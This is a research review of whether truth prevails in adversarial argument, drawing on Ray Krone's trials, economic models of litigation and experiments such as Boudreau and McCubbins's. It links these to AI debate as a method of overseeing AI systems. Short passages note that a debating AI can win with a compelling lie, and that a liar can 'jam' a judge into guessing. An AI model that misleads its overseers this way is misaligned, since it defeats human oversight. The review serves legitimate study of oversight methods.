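# Does the truth win adversarial argument? Evidence from courts, juries and fact-checking

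## What it means for the truth to win an argument

Many institutions settle questions of fact by letting two opposing sides argue in front of someone who knows less than either of them. Jury trials work this way, and since 2018 some AI researchers have proposed supervising advanced AI systems in a similar way. Both rely on the expectation that the side with the truth will tend to win.

Ray Krone's two murder trials in Arizona illustrate how hard it can be for jurors to tell who is right. Someone stabbed a Phoenix bartender, Kim Ancona, to death, and police arrested Krone on the last day of 1991. He said he had been asleep in bed. The killer left little useful evidence. The Innocence Project's *Cases Where DNA Revealed that Bite Mark Analysis Led to Wrongful Arrests* reports that there were no fingerprints, that the blood was of the victim's own type, and that the saliva came from someone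 with the most common blood type; nobody ran a DNA test. The state did have a bite mark on the body and an impression of Krone's uneven teeth in Styrofoam. Its main expert, Raymond Rawson, was a professor and deputy coroner with a persuasive manner. According to the Arizona Justice Project, he showed the jurors a video in which a mould of Krone's teeth seemed to fit the wound perfectly, the defence answered with a dentist who had far weaker credentials, and the jury convicted Krone.

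Krone won a new trial in 1996. This time, the Daily Herald reported, three leading forensic dentists testified for the defence that he could not have made the bite mark. The second jury also convicted him. In 2002 DNA testing matched a different man, and Krone went free.

A juror in that second trial could not test whether the teeth fitted the wound. She could only listen to people who claimed to know, and they contradicted each other. She was a lay judge, which here means anyone who decides a dispute without the expertise or information of those arguing it. A newspaper reader weighing a correction is also a lay judge, as is a person checking the work of an AI system that knows more than they do.

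### Two ways of finding facts, and a quarrel about one of them

Krone's trials followed adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a passive judge or jury chooses between them. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge directs the search for evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction in a 1991 opinion quoted in *Anti-Inquisitorialism* (Sklansky, 2009), saying that an adversarial judge decides based on what the parties present, without investigating.

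Adversarial and inquisitorial systems differ most visibly in how they handle witnesses. Mirjan Damaska compares the two in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). In an adversarial system, each party calls its own witnesses, often rehearses them, and draws out whatever helps its case. The opponent then tries to shake the testimony or turn it to advantage. In an inquisitorial system, witnesses belong to the court. The judge, who has read the case file, lets the witness tell the story without much interruption and then asks most of the questions, leaving the parties a few at the end. Officials' duties also differ. Under the *Germany Criminal Procedure Code* (2024), prosecutors must look for evidence that clears the suspect as well as evidence that incriminates, and the parties' applications do not bind the court when it applies the criminal law.

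These are ideal types, and real courts fall between them. Sklansky points out that most European judges and scholars call their modern systems "mixed", and that American courts have never agreed on what makes a procedure inquisitorial.

The classic claim for the adversarial method is that two opposing sides, each looking for evidence in its own favor and challenging the other's, bring out more of the truth than a neutral inquiry would. The U.S. Supreme Court made a well-known statement of this claim in *Herring v. New York* (1975). The complainant testified that the defendant had asked him for money and swung a knife at him, and the defendant testified that he had been at work, repairing a refrigerator. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, refused to hear closing arguments and found the defendant guilty. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling it the "very premise" of American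 criminal justice that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" will best convict the guilty and free the innocent. It added that closing argument will sometimes correct a judge who has made up his mind too early, and that a judge cannot know in which cases it will do so until he has heard it.

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, thought this was largely wishful. His book *Courts on Trial* has a chapter contrasting a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory, and Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, calls it a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods. Frank objected that a lawyer is trying to win, which often conflicts with helping the court discover what happened. A lawyer may win by keeping a damaging fact from the court or by making an honest witness look shifty.

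Damaska, who favored neither system, described some drawbacks of the adversarial one. A fact that suits neither party may never come up. A witness rehearsed by one side may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later mistake these additions for memories. Damaska also saw a drawback in the inquisitorial system, where a judge who has studied the file arrives with a theory and tends to be more receptive to testimony that fits it. He concluded that one could build an impressive speculative argument for either system, and that the question needed experiments.

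Krone's second trial is a problem for the classic claim because well-qualified witnesses did challenge the state's expert, and the challenge still failed. One case cannot show how often such challenges fail.

### The same premise in AI debate

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on the three researchers' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They considered whether this holds in any particular setting an empirical question. *(When) Is Truth-telling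 Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) noted that in some debates misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Work on the method continues in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Unlike a defence lawyer, who cannot switch to arguing for guilt, both debaters in the original design may choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer. Irving and his co-authors still thought that knowing when legal arguments do and don't reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

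### What to measure

"The truth usually wins" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The simplest measure is the share of disputes in which the judge ends up on the correct side. Interpreting it requires the unaided baseline, which is how often the judge would be right without hearing the argument. Subtracting that baseline gives the gain from argument. Subtracting how often the judge would be right after hearing only one side gives the gain from adding the opponent.

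Suppose the true side wins 70 disputes in 100. If the judge could otherwise only have guessed between two answers, about 50 decisions would have been correct, so the argument has produced about 20 extra correct decisions. Now take 100 criminal trials in which 70 of the defendants are guilty. A judge who convicts everyone without hearing any evidence is right 70 times. If a jury hears all 100 trials and also gets 70 right, the true side has won as often as in the first example, but the trials have produced no extra correct verdicts.

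The jury might still have done some good if it reached its 70 correct verdicts by convicting 45 of the guilty and acquitting 25 of the 30 innocent. It would then have sent five innocent people to prison, while a judge who convicted everyone would have sent thirty. Damaska warns against confusing the number of mistakes with their seriousness. Reducing the total is a matter of finding the truth, but deciding which mistakes are worse depends on other values.

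Comparing two-sided argument with one-sided argument matters because a judge can learn a good deal from a single interested party. In research on AI debate, the usual one-sided comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer that may be wrong. If judges decide 70 disputes in 100 correctly after hearing such an adviser, and still 70 after hearing two opponents, the second advocate has not improved their accuracy, even though both scores are well above chance. The comparison also depends on how often the lone adviser defends a wrong answer, since a judge who trusted an adviser who was always right would score 100.

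*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which human debaters argued over questions about short stories that the judges had not read. The judges began close to even between the two answers on offer, with an opening confidence between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Debate therefore improved accuracy by roughly 34 points over the unaided baseline of about 50%, and by 10 points over hearing one side. Most of the 34-point gain came from hearing any informed person quote from the story, so only the 10 points measure what opposition added.

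The truth advantage measures how much defending the truth helps a side win, separately from the side's skill. It is the chance *a* that a side wins when defending the true answer, minus the chance *b* that an equally skilled side wins when defending the false one. When evenly matched opponents argue against each other, exactly one side wins, so *b* is 1 − *a* and the advantage is 2*a* − 1. If the truth wins 70% of the time, the advantage is 40 percentage points.

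The raw win rate can mislead badly when the opponents are unequal. For example, a gifted advocate might beat a mediocre one 90% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong. If she always argues the true side, the truth wins nine times in ten, and an onlooker may attribute all of those wins to the truth. If the two advocates swap sides, the truth wins only half the time. Experimenters can deal with this by assigning sides at random, but courts cannot, because clients choose their lawyers or take the one the state provides. The gifted advocate's win rate is 40 points higher when she is right, but even a truth advantage that large doesn't prove that the arguments influenced the judge. A judge who ignored both speakers and would be right in 70% of disputes anyway would produce the same gap, since she would win 70% of the time when right and 30% when wrong.

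### Where the right answer comes from

Calculating any of these quantities requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer that the researcher knows independently of the verdict. Ground truth is scarce in real trials because courts hear cases whose facts are in dispute, and when a trial ends there is usually no better source to check the verdict against. Damaska thought this difficulty alone made it hardly possible to study the accuracy of actual courts. Researchers have found three imperfect substitutes.

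In the laboratory, researchers can set up a dispute whose right answer they already know. Damaska sketched such an experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. They would show the film to people who would serve as witnesses, perhaps adding a false witness, then run simulated trials under each procedure and compare the findings with the list. Michael and his colleagues did something similar with their short stories, since the experimenters knew the right answer and the judges could not look it up. Such experiments are artificial, because a student deciding a question about a science fiction story has less at stake than a juror, and the dispute has a clearer answer than most.

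A different approach has independent experts review real cases. Doctors might, for instance, read the file of a malpractice claim and judge whether the care was negligent. This lets researchers study disputes that people cared about, but the experts' opinions can be mistaken. A reviewer and a jury who see the same incomplete record can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong.

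Later exonerations come closest to certainty. When DNA from a crime scene matches another man, as it did in Krone's case, it shows that the verdict was wrong without anyone having to trust either side's dentist. But such cases are an unrepresentative sample. They require surviving biological evidence and someone to press for a test, often years later; Krone waited a decade. They are also overwhelmingly convictions, so they reveal little about guilty people whom juries acquitted.

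Even with a perfect record of the past, a court would still face Damaska's question, "Truth about what?" His example is a manslaughter charge after reckless driving. How fast the car was going and who was driving are external facts that a film could settle. What the driver knew or intended is also a matter of fact, though the court has to infer it. Whether he fell short of the care the law demands is a different kind of question, and calling an answer to it "true" means little more than that it fits the legal standard. A guilty verdict combines the answers to all these questions. Krone's juries had to decide an external fact, whose teeth made the mark, and DNA or a planted answer can show whether a judge got that kind of question right. *AI safety via debate* includes an example in which two systems argue over whether someone should take a holiday in Alaska or Bali. Part of that dispute can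 be checked, such as whether a passport will arrive in time, but the rest depends on what the traveller likes.

Courts also pursue aims other than accuracy. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, suggests listing the objectives a legal procedure should serve and then testing which system serves each best, as the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker tried to do in the 1970s. Damaska accepts that a method that is worse at finding facts may be preferable overall. Sklansky doubts most of the usual arguments for shunning inquisitorial procedure, but allows that parts of the adversarial system may help protect people against authoritarian abuse. Some of these protections, such as the confidentiality between lawyers and clients, keep information from the court. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) recounts how the former federal judge Marvin Frankel proposed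 cutting back this confidentiality, a change he himself called "radical". In *Herring*, the Supreme Court set aside the conviction because the defendant had lost his right to have counsel sum up his case, and it did not have to decide whether he had swung the knife.

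## Why opposed interests can bring facts out

Since Damaska wrote, economists have added several speculative arguments of their own, though with explicit assumptions. They model a trial as a game, setting out what each party knows, wants and can do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. These models can't show how real juries behave, but they are useful for working out what would have to be true for partisan argument to inform a judge. The answer is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

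### What one side hides, the other can show

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, meaning the judge can check it without relying on either side's word, so a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

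Suppose a burst pipe floods a shop and the owner sues her landlord. Invoices prove that the water reached stock worth $80,000, and a receipt proves that the owner later sold the damaged goods for $20,000, so her true loss is $60,000. Both parties know this and have copies of all the documents. The judge believes whatever the documents in front of him add up to and never considers whether any are missing. If the owner produces only the invoices, he will put the loss at $80,000. The landlord therefore has good reason to produce the receipt, which brings the figure down to $60,000.

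The same reasoning works for any set of documents. If a figure is too high, the landlord gains by completing the record, and if it is too low, the owner does. Only the true figure gives neither of them a reason to add to the record. The judge therefore makes the decision he would have made with full information, just by reading what the two sides submit.

This result depends mostly on the ban on forgery. If the owner could forge invoices for another $30,000 of stock, a judge who couldn't tell them from the landlord's honest records would have no particular reason to settle on $60,000. The conflict of interest matters because it guarantees that somebody wants to supply the missing fact. If an insurer were going to pay whatever the judge awarded, and the owner had secretly promised the landlord a share, neither would mention the salvage money. This is Damaska's worry about the fact that suits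 neither party, and Milgrom and Roberts allow for it. They found that competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated judge, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

A shrewd judge can sometimes learn the facts from only one party. In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) gives the example of a seller who can prove that his product meets one standard but does not mention a stricter one that it fails. A buyer who knows that the stricter standard exists, and that the seller would have said so if the product met it, will infer from his silence that it does not. Sellers who meet the stricter standard will therefore say so, leaving only the worst sellers with anything to hide. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) reaches a similar result for a sender who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport. In equilibrium,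 the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered.

Jurors would find it hard to correct for evidence they haven't seen. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) ran a laboratory study designed so that anyone who understood the problem could easily solve it, yet essentially no subject made the best correction for the missing evidence. In Milgrom and Roberts's argument, an opponent is valuable because he spares the judge from having to make this kind of correction.

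Even without forgery, the argument weakens when testifying costs money. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) starts with a case in which testimony always reveals the true damages but each party must pay a fixed sum to testify. Suppose everyone expects damages of about $100,000 and testifying costs $10,000. The plaintiff will testify only if the true figure is at least $110,000, and the defendant only if it is $90,000 or less. Between those figures, both stay silent and the judge awards $100,000, which may be wrong by up to $10,000. Emons and Fluet consider this partly a virtue, since the parties save their money exactly when the error would be small.

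*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that an additional informant can leave a judge worse off when disclosing evidence takes money or effort. An informant who starts with a different opinion from the judge expects further evidence to bring the judge closer to the informant's view, so he has less reason to disclose if he thinks somebody else will. When concealing or falsifying evidence is what takes money or effort, informants can instead encourage one another to reveal more.

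### Hand-picked evidence and a naive jury

The flooded shop case involved only two documents, and either party could complete the record in one step. More often, evidence comes in many small items, each side picks those that help its case, and no one sees them all. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, asked whether a jury could reach the right answer if it treated this selected evidence as a random sample.

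Froeb and Kobayashi's model, as Botelho describes it, resembles an experiment with a bent coin. The coin's chance of landing heads, *p*, stands for the defendant's liability. Both litigants know *p*, but the jury does not. Each litigant can flip the coin as often as he likes at a constant cost per flip. The plaintiff reports heads, the defendant reports tails, and the jury naively estimates *p* as the share of heads among the reported flips. Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

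This follows from the cost of finding evidence. If *p* is 0.75, the plaintiff needs on average 1⅓ flips to get a head and the defendant needs four to get a tail. If each flip costs *c*, a head costs the plaintiff *c/p* on average and a tail costs the defendant *c/(1 − p)*. Suppose they have reported *h* heads and *t* tails. One more head raises the jury's estimate by about *t/(h + t)²*, and one more tail lowers it by about *h/(h + t)²*. Each side keeps flipping until the next item costs as much as it is worth. Dividing one side's condition by the other's gives *t/h = (1 − p)/p*, so the share of heads among the reported flips is exactly *p*. Evidence is cheaper to find for the side the truth favors, so that side buys more of it.

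The jury may also arrive with a bias. In this model, a biased jury behaves as if it had seen some imaginary heads and tails before the trial. The same algebra applies with the imaginary flips included, so the side that the bias favours produces less evidence, the other side produces more, and the bias disappears. If the bias is so strong that the favoured side produces no evidence, the correction can be incomplete.

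The result can fail if evidence costs one side more than the other, or if jurors have a different kind of bias. If a flip costs the defendant twice what it costs the plaintiff, the jury arrives at double the true odds and will believe that a fair coin lands heads two times in three. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) replaced the imaginary flips, which add to the evidence, with a bias that multiplies it, and also let the scale of a party's case affect how the jury perceived it. In their model, competition no longer removed the bias and could make it worse. The theory does not specify which kind of bias jurors have.

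### Nine draws against one

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare two ways a court can estimate a quantity. An adversarial court uses the most favourable item of evidence that each party produces, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. They conclude that neither method is always better.

Suppose that each piece of evidence is a number drawn at random from within 1 of the truth, with every value in that range equally likely. The plaintiff shows the highest number he has found, the defendant shows the lowest she has found, and the judge takes the midpoint. If the plaintiff has made *n* draws, they divide the range, which is 2 wide, into *n* + 1 gaps whose average widths are all 2/(*n* + 1). His best item lies on average one gap below the top. That puts it above the truth by

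1 − 2/(*n* + 1) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

With nine draws, this is 0.8. If the defendant also has nine draws, her best item is on average 0.8 below the truth, and the expected error of the midpoint is zero. If she can afford only one draw, she has nothing to select from, and her item on average equals the truth. The midpoint is then on average too high by (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, which favours the richer side.

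The judge can still be wrong in any given case, because an expected error of zero means only that misses in the two directions cancel out on average. When each partisan has nine draws, the judge's typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13. A neutral investigator who averaged all 18 draws would typically miss by about 0.14, so the partisans do marginally better even though they discard 16 of the 18 items. When one partisan has nine draws and the other has one, the partisan midpoint typically misses by 0.50, while the average of the same ten draws would miss by only 0.18.

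In the example, inequality also misleads the judge most when the poorer side can't afford enough draws to find a decent item. When the richer side has *m* draws and the poorer side has *n*, the expected error is 1/(*n* + 1) − 1/(*m* + 1). A side with unlimited money can therefore raise the expected error to at most 0.1 if its opponent has nine draws, but to as much as 0.5 if its opponent has only one.

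This limit depends on the evidence never being more than 1 away from the truth. If much larger errors were possible, a party who kept searching would eventually find one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies an evaluator who sees only the most favourable of several observations. It finds that this selection can help or harm him, depending on how the data are distributed, and that frequent extreme values are among the conditions for harm. A judge who knew that the plaintiff had made nine draws and the defendant one could subtract 0.4, but parties don't usually disclose how many experts they consulted before choosing one.

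Unequal searching naturally results from unequal wealth. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they conclude that the inquisitorial rule may be better, because a person's wealth limits what he can spend on investigation under adversarial procedure, while an inquisitorial state can control all of the spending.

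### Why not send a neutral investigator?

An obvious reason to let the parties find the facts is that they know more than the judge. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), by Hyun Song Shin, assumes instead that an arbitrator who investigates for himself is on average as well informed as the two parties, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior. Shin attributes the difference to the burden of proof, which lets an arbitrator who hears two interested parties learn something even from a contest that looks inconclusive.

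Suppose a manufacturer and a customer dispute whether a machine was defective, and the two answers are equally likely at the start. The manufacturer has a 90% chance of holding proof of the truth, the customer has a 10% chance, and each produces proof only if it helps their own case. If neither produces proof, the arbitrator should find for the customer, because the manufacturer would very probably have proved that the machine was sound if it had been. That decision has a 90% chance of being right. Including the cases where one side does produce proof, the arbitrator is right 95% of the time. An investigator with a 50% chance of finding proof, the average of the two parties' chances, learns nothing when his search fails and has to guess, so he is right 75% of the time.

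The example slightly overstates the advantage of using opposed parties. An investigator with access to both parties' sources would be right 95.5% of the time, so the accuracy here does not come from partisanship itself. The example also requires a judge who knows which side should have had the proof, unlike Milgrom and Roberts's credulous reader. Shin attributes the parties' advantage to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information. In the example, if each party had a 50% chance of having the proof, the arbitrator would be right only 75% of the time, the same as the lone investigator.

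The parties discussed so far search because they care about the outcome. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers people who must be paid to search, and who can be paid only according to the decision that follows. Suppose a town may raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone, and will change it only if evidence turns up on one side and not on the other. Suppose also that an investigator gets a bonus for any change. Once he has found evidence for raising the limit, he would rather not look for evidence for lowering it, because finding any would cost him the bonus.

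Suppose each search costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in four. To get the investigator to search both sides, the town must offer him a bonus of $8,000, because with anything less he would do better to stop after one. He collects it three times in eight, so the town pays $3,000 on average for two searches that cost $2,000. With two advocates, each rewarded only if the limit moves her way, the town can offer each a bonus of about $5,333. Each collects three times in sixteen, so the town pays $2,000 on average in total. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would persuade the single investigator to search both sides.

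The problem would be smaller if the town could pay for evidence directly. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that reward the information provided as well as the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But these claims are about the cost of getting people to look for evidence, and don't establish that a judge will understand what the advocates find. An advocate who finds evidence against her own cause also has no reason to report it.

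### When the parties can lie at a price

Milgrom and Roberts ruled out forgery. Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* allows it but makes it costly. They suggest that expert witnesses charge more the more they distort the truth. In the model, both parties know the true damages, *x*. A party who reports a different figure pays a fixed fee plus half the square of the distortion, so large distortions cost much more than small ones. The judge knows these costs and wants to award the true amount.

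If the judge hears only the plaintiff, she exaggerates by exactly 1 unit. Up to that point, an extra unit of exaggeration costs her less than the extra unit of damages it would bring, and beyond that point it costs more. The judge expects this and subtracts 1, which gives him the right answer. She exaggerates even though he isn't fooled, because if she told the truth he would still subtract 1 and award her 1 unit too little.

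If the judge hears both parties, he averages their claims. Each claim counts for half, so each party gains half as much from lying. The plaintiff overstates by ½, the defendant understates by ½, and the average is correct. The combined cost of the lies is 0.25, down from 0.5 when he hears only one party, but both parties must now pay the fixed fee. Emons and Fluet also examine hearings in which the second party can respond to the first. They construct an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because any exaggeration by the first speaker would provoke one from the second.

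In this model, adding an opponent reduces the waste but does not change accuracy. A judge who hears one liar is already right every time if he knows exactly how much lying costs her, which is a very strong assumption. If lying costs the plaintiff half what he supposes, she will exaggerate by 2, he will subtract 1, and the award will be too high by 1. The model also has many possible equilibria, and Emons and Fluet select the one with the least falsification.

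When the parties can choose whether to testify, as in the 2011 version, they never both do. The side that the evidence favours testifies and exaggerates, and the other stays silent to save money. This prediction fits badly with trials like Krone's, where both sides called dentists.

### When the judge misreads the evidence

*Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* presents a model, the Dueling Experts Game, in which experts always contradict each other. Evidence is either good, meaning it bears on the question, or bad, meaning it is manufactured by an expert and worthless. An expert produces good evidence when it supports his side, and bad evidence when good evidence would not. The judge sometimes mistakes one kind for the other.

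In equilibrium, any good evidence available always reaches the judge, because it favours one of the two sides and that side's expert presents it. The verdict depends on the quality of the evidence, not of the experts. This preserves half of Milgrom and Roberts's conclusion. The facts come out, but the other expert presents fake evidence, and the judge has to decide which to believe. If he classifies each expert's evidence correctly 80% of the time and tosses a coin when both look equally good or bad, he will find for the right side 80% of the time, so the contest doesn't make him any better at assessing the evidence.

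Sometimes the parties agree on the evidence and dispute only its meaning, as the dentists did over the bite mark in Krone's case. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, model such a dispute over damages. Each side proposes an interpretation of the same facts, and the court picks the one that seems to explain them better. If the court can rank the interpretations perfectly, both sides propose the one that best explains the facts. If the plaintiff stretched the facts, the defendant could win with a more plausible interpretation that meant lower damages.

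When a court can make mistakes, stretching an interpretation makes it less likely to win but increases the award if it does, so both sides stretch. If they stretch by different amounts, the average award is biased towards the side with the less plausible and more extreme account. The bias fades as the court gets better at telling the two accounts apart or as evidence accumulates. This is nearly the opposite of the classic claim, and it can happen without forgery, hidden documents or a difference in wealth, as long as the judge can't quite tell which account fits. Procedure can't be relied on to correct the problem. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* presents a model in which cross-examination without proper safeguards makes decisions worse.

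### What the models jointly require

For partisan argument to inform an ordinary judge, the evidence must be verifiable, both sides must have comparable access to it, their interests must truly conflict, and the judge must be able to understand what they present. A judge who is suspicious enough can partly make up for a missing opponent, and one who knows how hard each side has searched can partly allow for unequal access. It is much harder to make up for a judge's inability to understand the evidence. The designers of AI debate hoped to make the evidence easier to understand by having the debaters narrow their dispute to a single small claim that a person could check.

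Krone's second trial had opposed interests and roughly comparable access to experts. It lacked evidence that the jurors could check for themselves.

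## Laboratory tests with rivals who know the answer

Models can show that a judge's ability to check evidence matters, but they can't show how well real listeners check it. The most direct test is to give the right answer to two people with opposite interests and count how often listeners are right after hearing both.

Boudreau and McCubbins came close to a pure test of this kind in *Nothing But the Truth* (2008), and they analysed the same experiments further in *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009). Their 324 participants, all taking undergraduate classes, had 60 seconds to answer each two-choice mathematics problem from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for a blank, so guessing every time would earn nothing on average.

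A control group worked alone. The experimenters picked two of the other participants at random to be experts and showed them the correct answer. The rest heard from both experts before answering. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other expert's pay worked the opposite way. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Listeners knew that one expert gained from their right answers and the other from their wrong ones, but not which was which. The experts sat behind partitions and the experimenters passed on only their answers, "a" or "b", so listeners couldn't judge them by voice or manner.

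In theory, listeners should ignore such experts. If one says "a" and the other "b", a listener who can't solve the problem has no reason to prefer either. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore tried three additions to this bare competition:

- **Fines.** An expert who gave a false answer lost $15, $5 or $1. With the $15 fine, the hostile expert would lose at least $9.50 by lying, even if everyone believed him, and at most $5.50 by telling the truth.
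- **Verification.** The experimenters checked the answers and silently replaced false ones before passing them on. They did this either every time or only when a die came up 1, 2 or 3. In some versions an expert caught lying also paid $1 or $2.
- **Reasons.** Each expert had three chances to give a reason and respond to the other, choosing from a menu of correct and incorrect reasons or writing their own. Listeners read the transcript and then had 60 seconds to answer.

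The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents. Weaker listeners are those who scored below the group's median on the SAT mathematics section, though some were still in the 87th percentile nationally. Hard problems are those that fewer than half of the control group got right.

| Treatment | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
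| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Bare competition | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Every answer verified | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

If nobody leaves a problem blank, adding 50 to the figure in cents gives the percentage of right answers. Weaker listeners would then be right about 57% of the time under competition alone and about 77% when they also read the experts' reasons.

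### Fines change the experts, reasons help the listeners

Fines worked by making the experts more honest. Each size of fine raised the chance that an expert told the truth by more than 40 percentage points, and the $1 fine worked about as well as the $15 one. Boudreau and McCubbins had not expected the $1 fine to work so well, because a hostile expert gains $1 for every listener whom a lie turns from right to wrong. He should therefore still lie whenever he expects to mislead two or more people.

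The fines correspond only loosely to penalties for perjury. The experimenters knew the truth, so they fined every false answer. A court can't do this, because it hears witnesses to find out what is true.

The exchange of reasons is closer to what happens in a trial, and it didn't make the experts any more honest. In those rounds the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so listeners faced a flat contradiction every time. Weaker listeners still earned 27 cents, about as much as the 26 cents they earned when the experimenters guaranteed that both answers were true. (Even with that guarantee some people answered wrongly. In conversations afterwards, they put it down to boredom, mistakes or curiosity about what would happen.)

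Reasons helped listeners only on easy problems, where they raised earnings from 25 cents to 45. On hard problems, listeners earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins think the reasons on hard problems either were too difficult for most listeners to understand or gave way to accusations of lying.

Reasons can help because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Suppose the problem is to find the price of a $40 coat after two successive discounts of 10%. One expert says $32, because the discounts add up to 20%. The other says $32.40, because the second discount applies to a price of $36. A listener who would have made the first expert's mistake can use the second expert's reason to verify the answer herself, so it doesn't matter which expert is on her side. If she can't follow either argument, she still has to choose between two strangers who contradict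 each other.

The individual figures are rough estimates from a statistical model, and some exceed the 50 cents that anyone could earn. In one treatment, which combined a 50% chance of verification with a $1 fine, listeners apparently did better on hard problems (43 cents) than on easy ones (35 cents). Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger listeners. The estimated gap shrank from 12 cents to 7, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −6 to 22 cents, so the gap may not have shrunk at all. The rise in weaker listeners' earnings from 7 cents to 27 is much better evidence that reasons helped.

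### When competition alone seems to help

According to the 2008 paper, competition improves decisions even without fines, verification or reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 figures, in which weaker listeners earned 7 cents after hearing two experts but 9 cents working alone.

Part of the explanation is how the 2008 paper measured improvement. Competition alone raised the share of problems that listeners got right, but it did not reliably raise their earnings. The share correct counts a blank as a wrong answer, so someone who starts guessing instead of leaving blanks will get more problems right without earning more on average. The experts may therefore have simply encouraged people to answer.

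The improvement came from rounds in which the hostile expert chose not to compete and gave the same true answer as the other expert. Hearing both experts give the true answer raised a listener's chance of being right by 37 percentage points. Listeners seem to have assumed that matching answers were true, and they were almost always correct, since both experts lied on the same problem only twice. Once Boudreau and McCubbins accounted for these rounds separately, bare competition had no reliable effect on either measure. When the experts disagreed, listeners had to rely on their own mathematics, which put the weaker ones at a disadvantage.

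Neither paper compares two experts with one, so the results don't show what the opponent added. A single expert who had to give reasons might have helped just as much.

### Adding a second sender

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) made the missing comparison between hearing from one sender and hearing from two rivals. They put 192 students into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and showed it to two senders. The third player, the decision-maker, had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted her to say positive, and the other always wanted negative. Unlike the listeners in the SAT experiments, she knew what each sender wanted. In some sessions only the first sender could report a number to her, and in others both could.

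A sender lost 8⅓ points for each unit by which he misstated the number and gained 800 points if the receiver made the guess he preferred. In theory, one sender is then enough to inform the receiver perfectly. Suppose she guesses "positive" only when he reports 96 or more. A sender with a negative number can't profit from reporting 96, because he would have to overstate the number by more than 96 units and would lose more than 800 points. A sender with a positive number can report 96 and lose less than he gains.

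Real players were less exact. Decision-makers guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two. Chance alone would have made them right half the time, so the first sender added about 22 percentage points and his opponent about 2. Average spending on misreporting rose from 86 points per group to 182, so each of the two senders spent about as much as the lone sender had. Emons and Fluet's model of costly lying also predicts no gain in accuracy from a second sender, but it predicts that the total cost of the lies will fall by half.

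Decision-makers were right 95% of the time when the two reports agreed on the sign, but only 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, when the reports conflicted. Agreement is informative because it means one sender has conceded against his own interest. Together with the overall average, these percentages imply that the reports agreed in a little over half of the rounds. Adding the second sender made decision-makers nearly certain to be right in those rounds but left them guessing in the rest, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

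A liar in this position can win disputes without being believed, by sending a message designed to leave the audience unsure who is telling the truth. Minozzi (2011) calls this tactic "jamming". When there are only two answers, an audience that gives up and guesses will side with the liar half the time.

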